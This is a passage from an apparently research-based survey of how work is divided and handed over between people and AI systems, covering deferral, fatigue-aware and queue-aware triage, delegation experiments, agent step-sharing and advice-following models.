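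Seeing the AI's answer made people less accurate. When they weren't told that the AI had deferred, a correct answer raised their accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7, for a net loss of 1.8 points. Correct answers helped less because people already got most of those images right on their own. The researchers had also chosen images so that the AI was wrong on exactly half, but it was wrong on only about 42% of all the images it deferred. At that rate, the net loss would be about 0.7 points.

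Bondi and colleagues don't expect these results to apply to other datasets or uses. When two experts on the Serengeti images took the same survey, the deferral message helped both, but the other effects looked somewhat different.

In medicine, a similar message had a serious drawback. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can each cause it, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. For the other, the words "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. These were the results for the conditions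 where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Alternatively, conditions with a visible prediction may have come to mind more easily. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may also have affected the results.

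Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may help, but the study was too small to test this, and the clinicians who had it were also older and more often physicians.

The clinicians made every decision themselves and got AI advice on only some cases, so the cases were not divided between them and the AI. The result still shows a risk for triage. A designer who estimated $h(x)$ from the cases without AI would have expected clinicians to miss 31% of needed treatments after a deferral, but they missed 42%.

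### Fatigue and a harder mix

Triage changes how many cases a person handles as well as which ones, and the number matters because people tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. Mou and colleagues draw on a study of trainee radiologists whose performance fell over each working day and partly recovered after the midday break, though less so towards the end of the week.

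Accuracy can also fall during simple tasks. Mou and colleagues found nine people who passed attention checks but whose accuracy at labelling small photographs fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. The researchers were looking for such people, so the finding gives little indication of how common the problem is.

None of these measurements comes from people working under triage. Triage might reduce fatigue by shortening the list of cases, or add to it by removing the easy cases that offer a rest. In the Serengeti project, Bondi and colleagues estimate that deferral would cut the images for human review from about 109,000 a month to about 1,000. The deferred images are much harder than the full set, and 54% of them are empty, compared with about 70% of all images. Volunteers who labelled the full range of images were right about 96% of the time. When the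 experiment's results are weighted to match the AI's real error rate on deferred images, participants would have been right about 60% of the time, hardly better than the AI's 58%.

Volunteers and paid participants may differ in skill, so the difficulty of the cases may not explain the whole gap. But a designer who assumed people would be 96% accurate on the cases the AI handed to them would greatly overestimate how well deferral works.

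Which cases people get depends on the triage policy. Hemmer and colleagues' AI modelled human error and sent people images that suited them. A policy based only on the AI's uncertainty tends to send people cases that are hard for both them and the AI.

A harder mix of cases lowers people's average accuracy even if $h(x)$ stays the same for every case. A policy that estimates $h(x)$ case by case already accounts for this. The harder mix makes those estimates wrong only if it changes how people judge a given case. For example, someone who sees much more disease than before might start to suspect it everywhere. The experiments above don't isolate this effect.

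### Out of control and out of practice

When control passes back and forth, the person may have done nothing for a while before they have to act. Mou and colleagues cite an experiment by Figalová and colleagues (2024) that recorded drivers' brain activity on a test track. Drivers showed more pronounced fatigue and mental underload in conditionally automated driving, in which the car drives itself but the person must be ready to take over. Brain recordings can show that a driver is less alert, but a triage policy must also account for how long that driver takes to regain control and how well they drive in the first seconds.

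Even a small lapse after a handover can change the best plan. In the earlier trip with three stretches of road, the best plan had the human take over for the heavy traffic and cost 7.5, while leaving the machine in control throughout cost 8. If the human's driving costs 0.5 more just after a handover, the two plans cost the same. A designer can add an average lapse to the switching cost, but if the lapse grows with the time the person has been inactive, the state has to include that time.

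Over months, people may also lose skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, reports that the data came from four centres in Poland between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021.

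Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

The study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The speed of the decline also raises the question of whether experienced doctors lost skill within a few months or just looked less carefully because they were used to having a detector. However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes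 Okumura and colleagues' findings on computer-aided detection as a reassuring signal.

The AI in the Polish centres gave advice, so the doctors still performed colonoscopies themselves. Under triage, a person can stop seeing some kinds of case altogether, but they will need their skill on those cases again if the machine fails or the policy changes. Loss of skill could also reduce practice further. If a doctor's error rate on some kind of case rises above the machine's, an updated policy sends those cases to the machine.

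### Policies that count the workload

If more work makes people worse, comparing the human with the machine one case at a time can waste the whole benefit of triage. Suppose a machine errs on 20% of cases. A doctor errs on 10% when they have almost nothing to do, and on two percentage points more for every tenth of the cases they take. If the doctor takes a fraction $b$ of the cases, the average error is

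$$0.2\,(1-b) + (0.1 + 0.2\,b)\,b \;=\; 0.2 - 0.1\,b + 0.2\,b^2$$

If a policy keeps sending cases to the doctor as long as the doctor does better than the machine, it stops at $b = 0.5$. At that point both err on 20% of cases, so the team does no better than the machine alone. The best share is $b = 0.25$, which gives an average error of 18.75%. Sending the doctor another case helps only if the doctor's advantage on that case outweighs the errors it adds on the others.

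Zhang and colleagues built this idea into FALCON, a method that they published in April 2026. Its state contains the current image and the workload $\rho$, the number of images the human has taken so far in the session. Each image that goes to the human adds one to $\rho$, while an image that the AI handles adds nothing. The human's accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls:

$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\,(\rho/\rho_1)^2 & \text{if } \rho \le \rho_1 \\[4pt] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{\,k(\rho-\rho_2)}} & \text{if } \rho > \rho_1 \end{cases}$$

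Here $\rho_1$ is the workload at the peak, $\rho_2$ is the workload halfway through the decline, and $k$ sets how steep the decline is. For example, a person might start at 80% accuracy, peak at 95% after five images, fall to about 73% after a hundred, and level off near 50%. The human's expected loss is now $1-w(\rho)$, so it depends on what the policy has already sent them.

FALCON learns its policy with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Yan and colleagues also used. It keeps the human share of the work between a lower and an upper limit by using a penalty for each. The penalty for too much human work rises while the share is above the upper limit, much as $\tau$ does in the threshold rule, and the penalty for too little rises while the share is below the lower limit. A good policy gives the person the images where they help most during the hours when they are least tired.

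On four image datasets, FALCON was between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the next-best method, averaged over all human shares from zero to one. The gain depended on how fast people tired. These are the average accuracies on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, when each method had trained on the same pattern of fatigue:

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best other method |
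|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Peaks, then declines gradually | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% | 72.4% | 67.4% |

All of these people were simulated, and most of them tired far more than the radiologists in the mammogram study. In the main test on CIFAR-100, where FALCON gained 3.0 points, their accuracy fell from 80–100% to 40–50%, while the radiologists' rate fell by 12 points. Zhang and colleagues also tested FALCON with a simulated person whose performance declined as the radiologists' did, and it still beat the other methods. However, the answers in that test were still simulated, and the images were slides of colon tissue instead of mammograms.

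At any given workload, the simulated person is equally likely to err on every image, so the policy can't divide the images according to the person's strengths and weaknesses. Much of the benefit of dividing the work therefore comes from letting the person rest. When the simulated person barely tired, sharing the images showed no advantage over leaving them all to one party. FALCON also treats every image as equally tiring and allows no recovery until the next session, even during a break.

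### Policies that follow a recent record

A fatigue curve doesn't account for a person having a bad day for some other reason. The method from Mou and colleagues uses the consistent loss from Mozannar and Sontag but lets the score for deferring change over time, without following a set curve. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one case to the next, receives each new case along with whether the person's last checked answer was right. If the AI handled the previous case, there is no new human answer to check, so the network keeps the old result.

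Mou and colleagues also tried the method on chest X-rays. The simulated expert's performance varied over the week in the same pattern as the trainee radiologists', but the researchers exaggerated the variation to make differences between methods easier to see. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a system scores a random X-ray with a given finding higher than a random one without it. AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836 when the simulated expert followed the average pattern of the trainees' general work, and from 0.774 to 0.806 when it followed the pattern from the emergency department.

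However, a simpler version with a separate deferral rule for each point in the day did just as well on the X-rays. On the photographs, withholding the person's record lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points when the person followed their usual pattern. When one person's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points, including the record raised the team's accuracy by 0.58 points.

In these tests the person's accuracy depends on the time, regardless of what the policy sends them. The policy can therefore avoid giving cases to a tired person, but it can't prevent tiredness the way FALCON tries to. Mou and colleagues also point out that an employer could use the records to monitor workers. They add that people should still be able to overrule the AI when it takes over cases from someone it rates as unreliable.

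### When each case delays the others

Extra work can also do harm by making other cases wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* gives the exact rule for a language model that can pass questions to a team of experts. The model should pass a question on if the expected cost of its own error exceeds the cost of a review plus the expected increase in later costs from a longer queue.

Suppose $n$ questions are waiting, each costs $c_{\text{wait}}$ per round, and the experts finish one question in a round with probability $\mu$. If no more arrive, clearing the queue costs

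$$c_{\text{wait}}\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2\mu}$$

so one more question adds $c_{\text{wait}}(n+1)/\mu$. Let an error cost 1, a round of waiting 0.01, and a review take two rounds on average ($\mu = 0.5$). Adding a question to an empty queue then costs 0.02, and adding it behind nine others costs 0.20. With nine waiting, the model should keep most questions on which its chance of error is below about 20%, even if an expert would surely get them right.

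Only reviewed questions reveal the model's errors, so a system that overestimated the model's accuracy early on might stop sending questions to experts and never correct the estimate. The algorithm therefore starts from the assumption that the model is always wrong, and lowers its estimate of the error rate only as reviews justify it. In tests on mathematics and medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts finished each question before the next arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they worked more slowly.

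The paper also describes a related model by Lykouris and Weng, in which the system chooses which cases to admit and the order of their reviews. The benchmark in that model assumes that each case is reviewed immediately, while the benchmark in the newer model is the best policy that faces the same queue as the algorithm.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* models experts as always right, however long the queue, while FALCON models experts who make more mistakes as they tire but never keep a case waiting. If radiologists read faster and less carefully as their list grows, a policy that counts only waiting time would send them too many cases.

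## Who decides on a handover

In the models of fatigue and queues, software assigns the cases and people handle the ones they are given. In many handovers, though, the human or the agent decides, as when a driver grabs the wheel, a programmer tells a coding agent to carry on without asking, or the agent stops to ask a question. Whoever decides has to judge whether the human or the machine would do better on the next piece of work, that is, the sign of $m(x)-h(x)$. The possible deciders know different things about the two parties, so they make different mistakes.

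| Who decides | What the decider needs to know | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Its designer has to know beforehand which kinds of case suit the human and which suit the machine | It treats an unusual case like any other of its kind, and it doesn't change when the people or the software do |
| A learned triage policy | Both parties' expected losses on each case, estimated from records | The records are thin, or come from people working under other conditions |
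| The person | Their own chance of being right and the machine's, usually before seeing its answer | They misjudge themselves, or trust the machine because of how it did on something else |
| The agent | Its own chance of being right, and whether this person would do better | It is confident when wrong, or asks someone who can't help |

A fixed rule has the advantage that everyone can know it in advance. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. The rule is based on the type of action, so a harmless command triggers the same question as a dangerous one. If one command in 200 would do damage (an invented figure), the user has to read 199 harmless ones for each one worth stopping. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention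 to what they approve. The agent then in effect makes the decisions that the rule assigns to the person. Users can also adopt the opposite fixed rule by switching off every prompt, but Anthropic considers this unsafe in most situations.

A learned triage policy can treat two commands of the same type differently if it has good estimates of the human's and the agent's losses. People and agents who decide for themselves when to hand over can manage without these estimates, but they need to know their own limits.

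### When people delegate

Expert quiz players should be good at deciding when to hand over to an AI, because they know the game and have years of practice at judging when they know an answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues ran two tournaments for *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one type of question, a moderator reads out clues that get steadily easier, and any human or AI player can buzz in and answer. If the answer is wrong, the whole team is shut out of the question and can lose points. Nobody can check an AI's answer before it is given. The team can only mute an AI between questions, which stops it from buzzing for the rest of the game, so leaving it unmuted amounts to delegation.

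One quiz question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI buzzed in and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active throughout, and that the teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted too aggressively and lost points that its AIs would have won. Teams rarely muted at the best moment. Only 9% of mutings were timed best, while 73% came too late and 18% came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions, or about half a game.

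Some of the lateness was unavoidable, because a team mostly learns that an AI is unreliable by watching it fail. The estimates are also uncertain, because when an AI buzzed early and got it wrong, nobody can know whether a human teammate would otherwise have answered correctly.

In the other type of question, the same players gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then settled on a final answer. They generally did well. In the published version of the study, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion, and that wrong suggestions misled them 1.5% of the time. But when one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong initial answer, the rate of missed opportunities rose to 60.7%. These percentages and the muting figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much harder delegation is. However, a team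 that sees an answer can check it against the question, while a team deciding whether to mute an AI has only its record to go on.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how people form a view of that record. Its 240 participants did three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. Each task had ten questions, and for each one participants chose to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the right answer, and said how likely the AI was to get the next one right and how confident they were in themselves.

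Participants adjusted their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, suppose someone puts the AI's accuracy at 50%, about as firmly as if they had already seen four answers, two of them correct. After one more correct answer, Bayes' rule would raise the estimate to 60%, while an adjustment half as large would raise it to 55%.

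They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Each extra 10 points of believed accuracy at the end of a task added about 3 points to the starting estimate for the next. Someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was 90% accurate would therefore start the grammar task with an estimate about 9 points higher than someone who had finished believing it was 60% accurate. The grammar questions had only two possible answers, so an AI that was right 30% of the time did worse than random guessing, and delegating to it was likely to be a mistake.

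These beliefs affected whether participants delegated. The odds of delegating rose by about 21% for every 10-point increase in the AI's believed accuracy, with self-confidence held constant (calculated from the published coefficients). They fell by about 14% for every 10-point increase in self-confidence. Participants in the experiment saw the right answer even to questions they had delegated, whereas people who delegate real work often find out much later, or never, whether it went well.

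To delegate well, people need to judge their own ability as well as the AI's. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports an image-classification experiment in which results improved when the AI delegated to people but not when people delegated to the AI. The participants were willing to use the AI and followed a sensible strategy, but they couldn't tell which images they were likely to get wrong.

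When a person decides which cases to hand over, the team's accuracy can depend on whether they know which cases they find hard. Suppose a machine is right on 75% of cases of every kind, and a person is right on 95% of one half of the cases and 45% of the other half. If the person can tell the halves apart and delegates the hard one, the team is right 85% of the time. If they can't and delegate a random half, they average 70% on the cases they keep, and the team is right 72.5% of the time, which is worse than leaving every case to the machine.

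People also decide whether to delegate for reasons that have little to do with errors. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults, who were more willing to hand over communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. People who expected automation to make an activity less fulfilling wanted less of it. Privacy concerns did not predict the answers after accounting for other factors. These are stated preferences about imagined agents, but they suggest that many people see machine control as a drawback in itself, regardless of what the machine does.

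### Building an agent for the cases people hand over

If people choose when to use an agent, its designer can take that choice into account. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that people can't see everything that matters about a case. They have to treat all the cases that look alike to them the same way, and either delegate or keep the whole group. Greenwood and colleagues call such a group a *human category*. The machine also has access to only some of the facts, so it has its own categories.

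Suppose a traveller uses a shopping agent to buy coach tickets, and the task is to set the highest price worth paying. The traveller knows whether the date of the trip is flexible. The agent knows how many seats are left. All four situations are equally likely, and these (invented) limits would be right:

| | Plenty of seats | Nearly sold out |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible date | $10 | $12 |
| Fixed date | $10 | $30 |

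The two fixed-date trips look identical to the traveller, so the best they can do is set one limit of $20 for both, which is wrong by $10 every time. If the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 100. For flexible trips they set a limit of $11, and the loss is 1.

An agent built to work alone has the opposite problem, because it can't see whether the date is fixed. When seats are plentiful it sets $10, which is always right. When the coach is nearly full, its best choice is $21, halfway between $12 and $30. Its average loss is 40.5 for both flexible and fixed trips. A sensible traveller therefore keeps the flexible trips and delegates the fixed ones, and the average loss across both is 20.75.

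But this agent ignores what it could learn from the request. The traveller asks for help only when the date is fixed, so the agent could assume that it is and set $30 whenever the coach is nearly full.

| Agent's limits | Average loss alone | Average loss with the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $21 | 40.5 | 20.75 |
| $10 and $30 | 81 | 0.5 |

The specialised agent makes the better partner even though it is twice as bad as the stand-alone agent when working alone, because all its mistakes are on flexible trips, where nobody uses it. The gap between the two teams has no upper limit. If the $30 in the example were $300 or $3,000, the team with the stand-alone agent would do increasingly badly, while the team with the specialised agent would stay at 0.5.

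In general, write $h(C)$ and $m(C)$ for the average losses of the human and the machine over a human category $C$, and $P(C)$ for how often it comes up. If the person always delegates to whichever party does better on average, the team's loss is

$$\sum_{C} P(C)\,\min\{\,h(C),\; m(C)\,\}$$

Greenwood and colleagues prove that designing the best agent reduces to choosing which human categories it should serve. The agent's best action is then the average of the right actions over those categories alone, given what it can observe.

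The choice is hard because adding one category changes what the agent does in all the others, so the designer can't judge them one at a time. A person who can see ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 categories, which makes $2^{1024}$ possible sets. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would also find the largest group of mutually connected points in certain networks. Most computer scientists think no fast method exists for finding that group.

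Some versions of the problem are easier. An efficient algorithm finds the best agent if the right action is the sum of two parts, one that depends on what the human sees and one that depends on what the machine sees, and the two sets of facts are independent. Another efficient algorithm works if either party sees only a few facts that the other doesn't.

A company might also get there by trial and error. It could release the stand-alone agent, notice that travellers use it only for fixed dates, retrain it on those trips and repeat. In the coach example, this finds the best agent in one round. But like Okati and colleagues' alternating algorithm, it can stop at a design that is only locally best. In one of Greenwood and colleagues' examples, repeated redesign ended with an agent whose actions were nearly the opposite of the best agent's. In their simulations, where the right action was a weighted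 sum of independent facts, redesign usually came close to the best result when there were many facts to observe.

A company may instead want people to use its agent as much as possible. If the $30 in the example is changed to $20, the traveller alone would set $15 for fixed dates and lose 25. An agent with limits of $10 and $13.20 now loses less than the traveller on both kinds of trip (0.72 against 1, and 23.12 against 25). The traveller therefore uses it every time, and the average loss is 11.9. The specialised agent would be used half as often but would reduce the average loss to 0.5.

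All of this assumes that people know whether they or the machine do better on average in each category. Biswas and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that. Wrong delegation also does more harm with a specialised agent. At the original prices, the specialised coach agent stops being the better choice if the traveller mistakenly delegates more than a third of the flexible trips.

### Sharing a task step by step

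Language model agents carry out tasks as a series of steps, such as searches, clicks or commands. A person can take any of these steps instead, so someone or something has to decide who takes the next one.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, trained a triage policy called ReHAC. Before each step, a small language model chooses whether the agent or the human takes it. Its training reward is the final task score minus a penalty for each human step, usually 8 points out of 100.

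In most of the tests, GPT-3.5 was the agent and GPT-4, a stronger model, stood in for the human. On questions that require several searches of Wikipedia, the "human" took 51% of the steps and the score was 46.9, against 22.4 for the agent alone. However, choosing between them by coin toss at each step used the "human" almost as often and scored 42.7, so most of the gain came from having a better model take about half the steps. The policy was more useful on database queries, where the "human" took only 4% of the steps but closed almost half of the gap between the agent and the "human".

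Feng and colleagues also tried prompting the agent to decide whether it or a human should take the next step. On the database queries, it called on the human for 10% of the steps and scored 59.3, while the learned policy did so for 4% and scored 62. With 100 test questions, that difference in score could be due to chance, but the agent clearly asked for help more often without scoring higher. On the Wikipedia questions, it asked too rarely, calling on the human for 34% of the steps and scoring 40.5.

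In a further test on the Wikipedia questions, real people carried out the steps assigned to the human. Both ways of sharing the steps did better than the human or the AI agent alone, even after subtracting the control cost.

In *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the person decides when to take over and when to hand control back. CowPilot is a browser extension in which an agent proposes its next action on a web page, highlights it for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the person objects. The person can also pause the agent and take some steps before handing control back. Three of the researchers acted as the human user on 27 web tasks.

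| System and task | Who decides | Human share of steps | Together | Agent alone | Human alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReHAC, Wikipedia searches | Learned policy | 51% | 46.9 | 22.4 | 54.8 |
| ReHAC, questions with implicit reasoning | Learned policy | 20% | 66.0 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| ReHAC, database queries | Learned policy | 4% | 62.0 | 53.0 | 73.0 |
| CowPilot with GPT-4o | The person | 15% | 95% | 48% | 89% |
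| CowPilot with Llama 8B | The person | 47% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

(ReHAC's figures are task scores out of 100, with GPT-4 as the human. CowPilot's are success rates with real people.)

With GPT-4o as the agent, people took 1.1 of the 7.5 steps in an average task, and the two together succeeded about twice as often as the agent alone. Their success rate was 95%, compared with 89% for people alone, a difference of less than two tasks out of 27. With the much weaker Llama model, people took nearly half of the steps, and the two together succeeded less often than people alone.

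The human share of steps understates the human's work, because someone who has five seconds to object to each click has to watch every click, including the 85% they leave alone. People usually stepped in when the agent was visibly stuck or did something obviously wrong, such as opening the customer list to look for an order. A person deciding this way will tend to miss mistakes that look reasonable. These experiments also used models from 2023 and 2024, and a current agent would probably need help with far fewer steps.

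Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, dropped the turns altogether. The person and the agent work in a shared document or notebook, and either can act or send a message at any time. The agent chooses repeatedly between working, writing to the person and waiting. In 150 sessions, 99 people used it to plan trips, analyse tables of data or write the related-work section of a paper. Users preferred the joint result to that of a fully autonomous agent in 86% of the sessions on travel, 74% on data and 66% on papers. (They may have liked a plan better for having helped to shape it.)

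Between 21% and 32% of people's own actions changed the work directly. Most of the rest were communication with the agent, so these figures aren't comparable with the shares of steps in the table. The share of direct changes was highest for paper-writing, where users had strong views and often had to give the agent step-by-step instructions. They were also least satisfied with that task.

The agent was weak at deciding when to speak up. Communication failed in 65% of the sessions, for example because the agent kept working without reporting its progress. In 40%, it lost track of the situation. One agent kept hitting the same error while running code, and neither asked for help at the right time nor used the suggestions it got. Sharing the work also made some tasks less likely to be finished when a language model played the user and the number of steps was limited. GPT-4o completed 87% of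 travel plans alone and about 74% with the simulated user. Real users got every task finished because they pushed for it.

How often an agent involves a person is a poor guide to how well it decides. An agent may ask often because the person can help, or because it can't do the task itself. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a maze game to separate these two reasons. The agent and a person each have a piece on the board, and the team wins when either piece reaches the target. On every turn, the agent either moves its own piece or gives the move to the person, with or without a suggested direction. The researchers first tested how well each model could solve such mazes alone. In the team games, they varied which piece started closer to the target. Four of the researchers played the human role, in 480 games.

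| Model | Solves the maze alone | Gives first move to person: agent closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

Command R involved the person on about 42% of first moves, averaged over the three conditions, which was more than any other model. But it did so more often when the distances were equal than when the person was closer. The three strong models involved the person mainly when it helped, but they still made the first move themselves in about a fifth of the games where the person's route was two moves shorter.

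No model gave up the first move without suggesting a direction. That was reasonable here because the model saw the whole maze, while the person saw only the part around their own piece. GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen also finished every game within the ten-turn limit, so a poor choice could waste moves but never made them lose.

The agent's decision is unusually easy in the maze, because it can work out from the map exactly how useful the person is. In most tasks, an agent has to notice that it is unsure and then guess what the person knows. The quiz tournaments suggest that agents can't be relied on to notice when they are unsure. When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at predicting who was right.

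### How often agents stop and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides some evidence from everyday use. It analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's models through its programming interface. According to the summary that CFA UK reposted, new users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of their sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions behind them, according to notes on the report at jc-aiwiki.

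The two trends are consistent. New users rely on the fixed rule and approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users tend to let the agent work and take over when something looks wrong, much as people did with CowPilot. That is probably a better use of their attention, but the figures don't show whether they step in early enough. People who keep using the tool for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who stop.

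The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it pauses to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, and more than twice as often as it does on simple tasks, according to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*. This is what one would want from an agent that recognises difficulty, but an agent could pause at these rates and still stop at the wrong moments.

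Many of these stops are only partial handovers, in which the person makes one decision and the agent carries on. In 35% of the stops the agent offers a choice between approaches, in 21% it requests diagnostic information, and in 13% it asks about a vague request. People most often interrupt to supply technical context that the agent lacks (32% of interruptions). In those cases the agent could have asked, but either didn't detect that anything was missing or went ahead without it.

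## Division compared with advice that people can ignore

Control passes between an agent and a user when the agent stops to ask or the user interrupts it, but when the agent only gives advice, the user always acts.

The two arrangements combine the same two policies. Under division, the designer's triage policy decides which of them applies in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_M(a \mid s) & \text{if } d(s)=M \\ \pi_H(a \mid s) & \text{if } d(s)=H \end{cases}$$

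Under advice, suppose the person follows a recommendation with probability $\theta$, the *adherence*, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \theta\,\pi_M(a \mid s) + (1-\theta)\,\pi_H(a \mid s)$$

Under division, the designer sets the weight on the machine's policy to one or zero in each state, whereas under advice the weight is $\theta$ and the person's behaviour determines it. If someone followed every recommendation in the states where the machine does better and none in the others, advice would lead to the same actions as a good triage policy.

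Suppose a case doesn't affect any others, and a person follows the machine's advice with probability $\theta$ whether or not it is right. The expected loss is then $\theta\,m(x) + (1-\theta)\,h(x)$. This lies between the machine's loss and the human's, so advice can't beat division by a designer who knows which loss is lower. Advice can do better only if people follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. For example, if a machine errs on 20 cases in 100, and a person corrects half of those errors but wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers, errors fall from 20 to 14. If the machine errs on only 4 cases, the same habits raise errors to 6.8. People advised by a very accurate machine therefore need to be very selective about overruling it.

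### When the best decision is bad advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, ask what a system should recommend to people who will follow only some of its recommendations. When the cases are separate, it should recommend the best action every time. But in a chain of decisions, a good first action may depend on the right follow-up, which the person may not take.

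Suppose a doctor could start a patient on an unfamiliar drug that needs a careful change of dose a week later. This risky first step is worth 10 if the doctor follows the next recommendation and −10 if not. A safe first step, the usual drug, is worth 4 whatever happens next. The expected value of the risky step is

$$10\,\theta - 10\,(1-\theta) = 20\,\theta - 10$$

With an adherence of 0.6, the risky step is worth 2, so the system should advise the safe step. It should advise the risky step only if adherence is above 0.7. An agent that takes both steps itself gets 10, because nobody can ignore its second step.

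The doctor may also ignore the first recommendation and prescribe the usual drug. If the system recommends the risky step anyway, the expected result at an adherence of 0.6 is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.8$, which is worse than giving no advice. The damage is greatest at an adherence of 0.35, because doctors who follow advice less often rarely start the drug, and those who follow it more often are more likely to manage the dose correctly.

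The machine can avoid this problem without taking both steps. If the doctor decides which drug to start and the machine then sets the dose, the risky step is worth 10 whenever the doctor takes it. Recommending it is then worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 4 = 7.6$. Dividing the work this way recovers 3.6 of the 6 points between the best advice and full automation.

For longer chains, the system can work backwards from the end, as the switching policies did. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use rewards and an endless horizon, but for costs over a fixed number of steps their recursion becomes

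$$v_t(s) = \theta \min_a \Big( c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s') \Big) + (1-\theta) \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid s) \Big( c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s') \Big)$$

A switching policy can choose the better driver at each step, but an adviser has to plan for the person's habits in every state, including states the person would never have reached without the advice. This planning is no harder than solving an ordinary Markov decision process, because the designer can build those habits into the costs and transition probabilities.

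The best advice changes in jumps as adherence rises, as it does at 0.7 in the example. When adherence is close enough to one, the system can recommend the best decisions as if people always followed its advice. When it is close enough to zero, the system should recommend what people already do. Advice that takes adherence into account never does worse than no advice, but advice that ignores adherence can do worse, with no limit on how much.

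These results don't depend much on why people ignore advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the same recommendations are best whether people ignore advice at random or on the worst possible occasions, provided that adherence never falls below $\theta$. But if people will change their habits in only a limited number of states, even estimating the worst outcome of a given set of recommendations is computationally hard.

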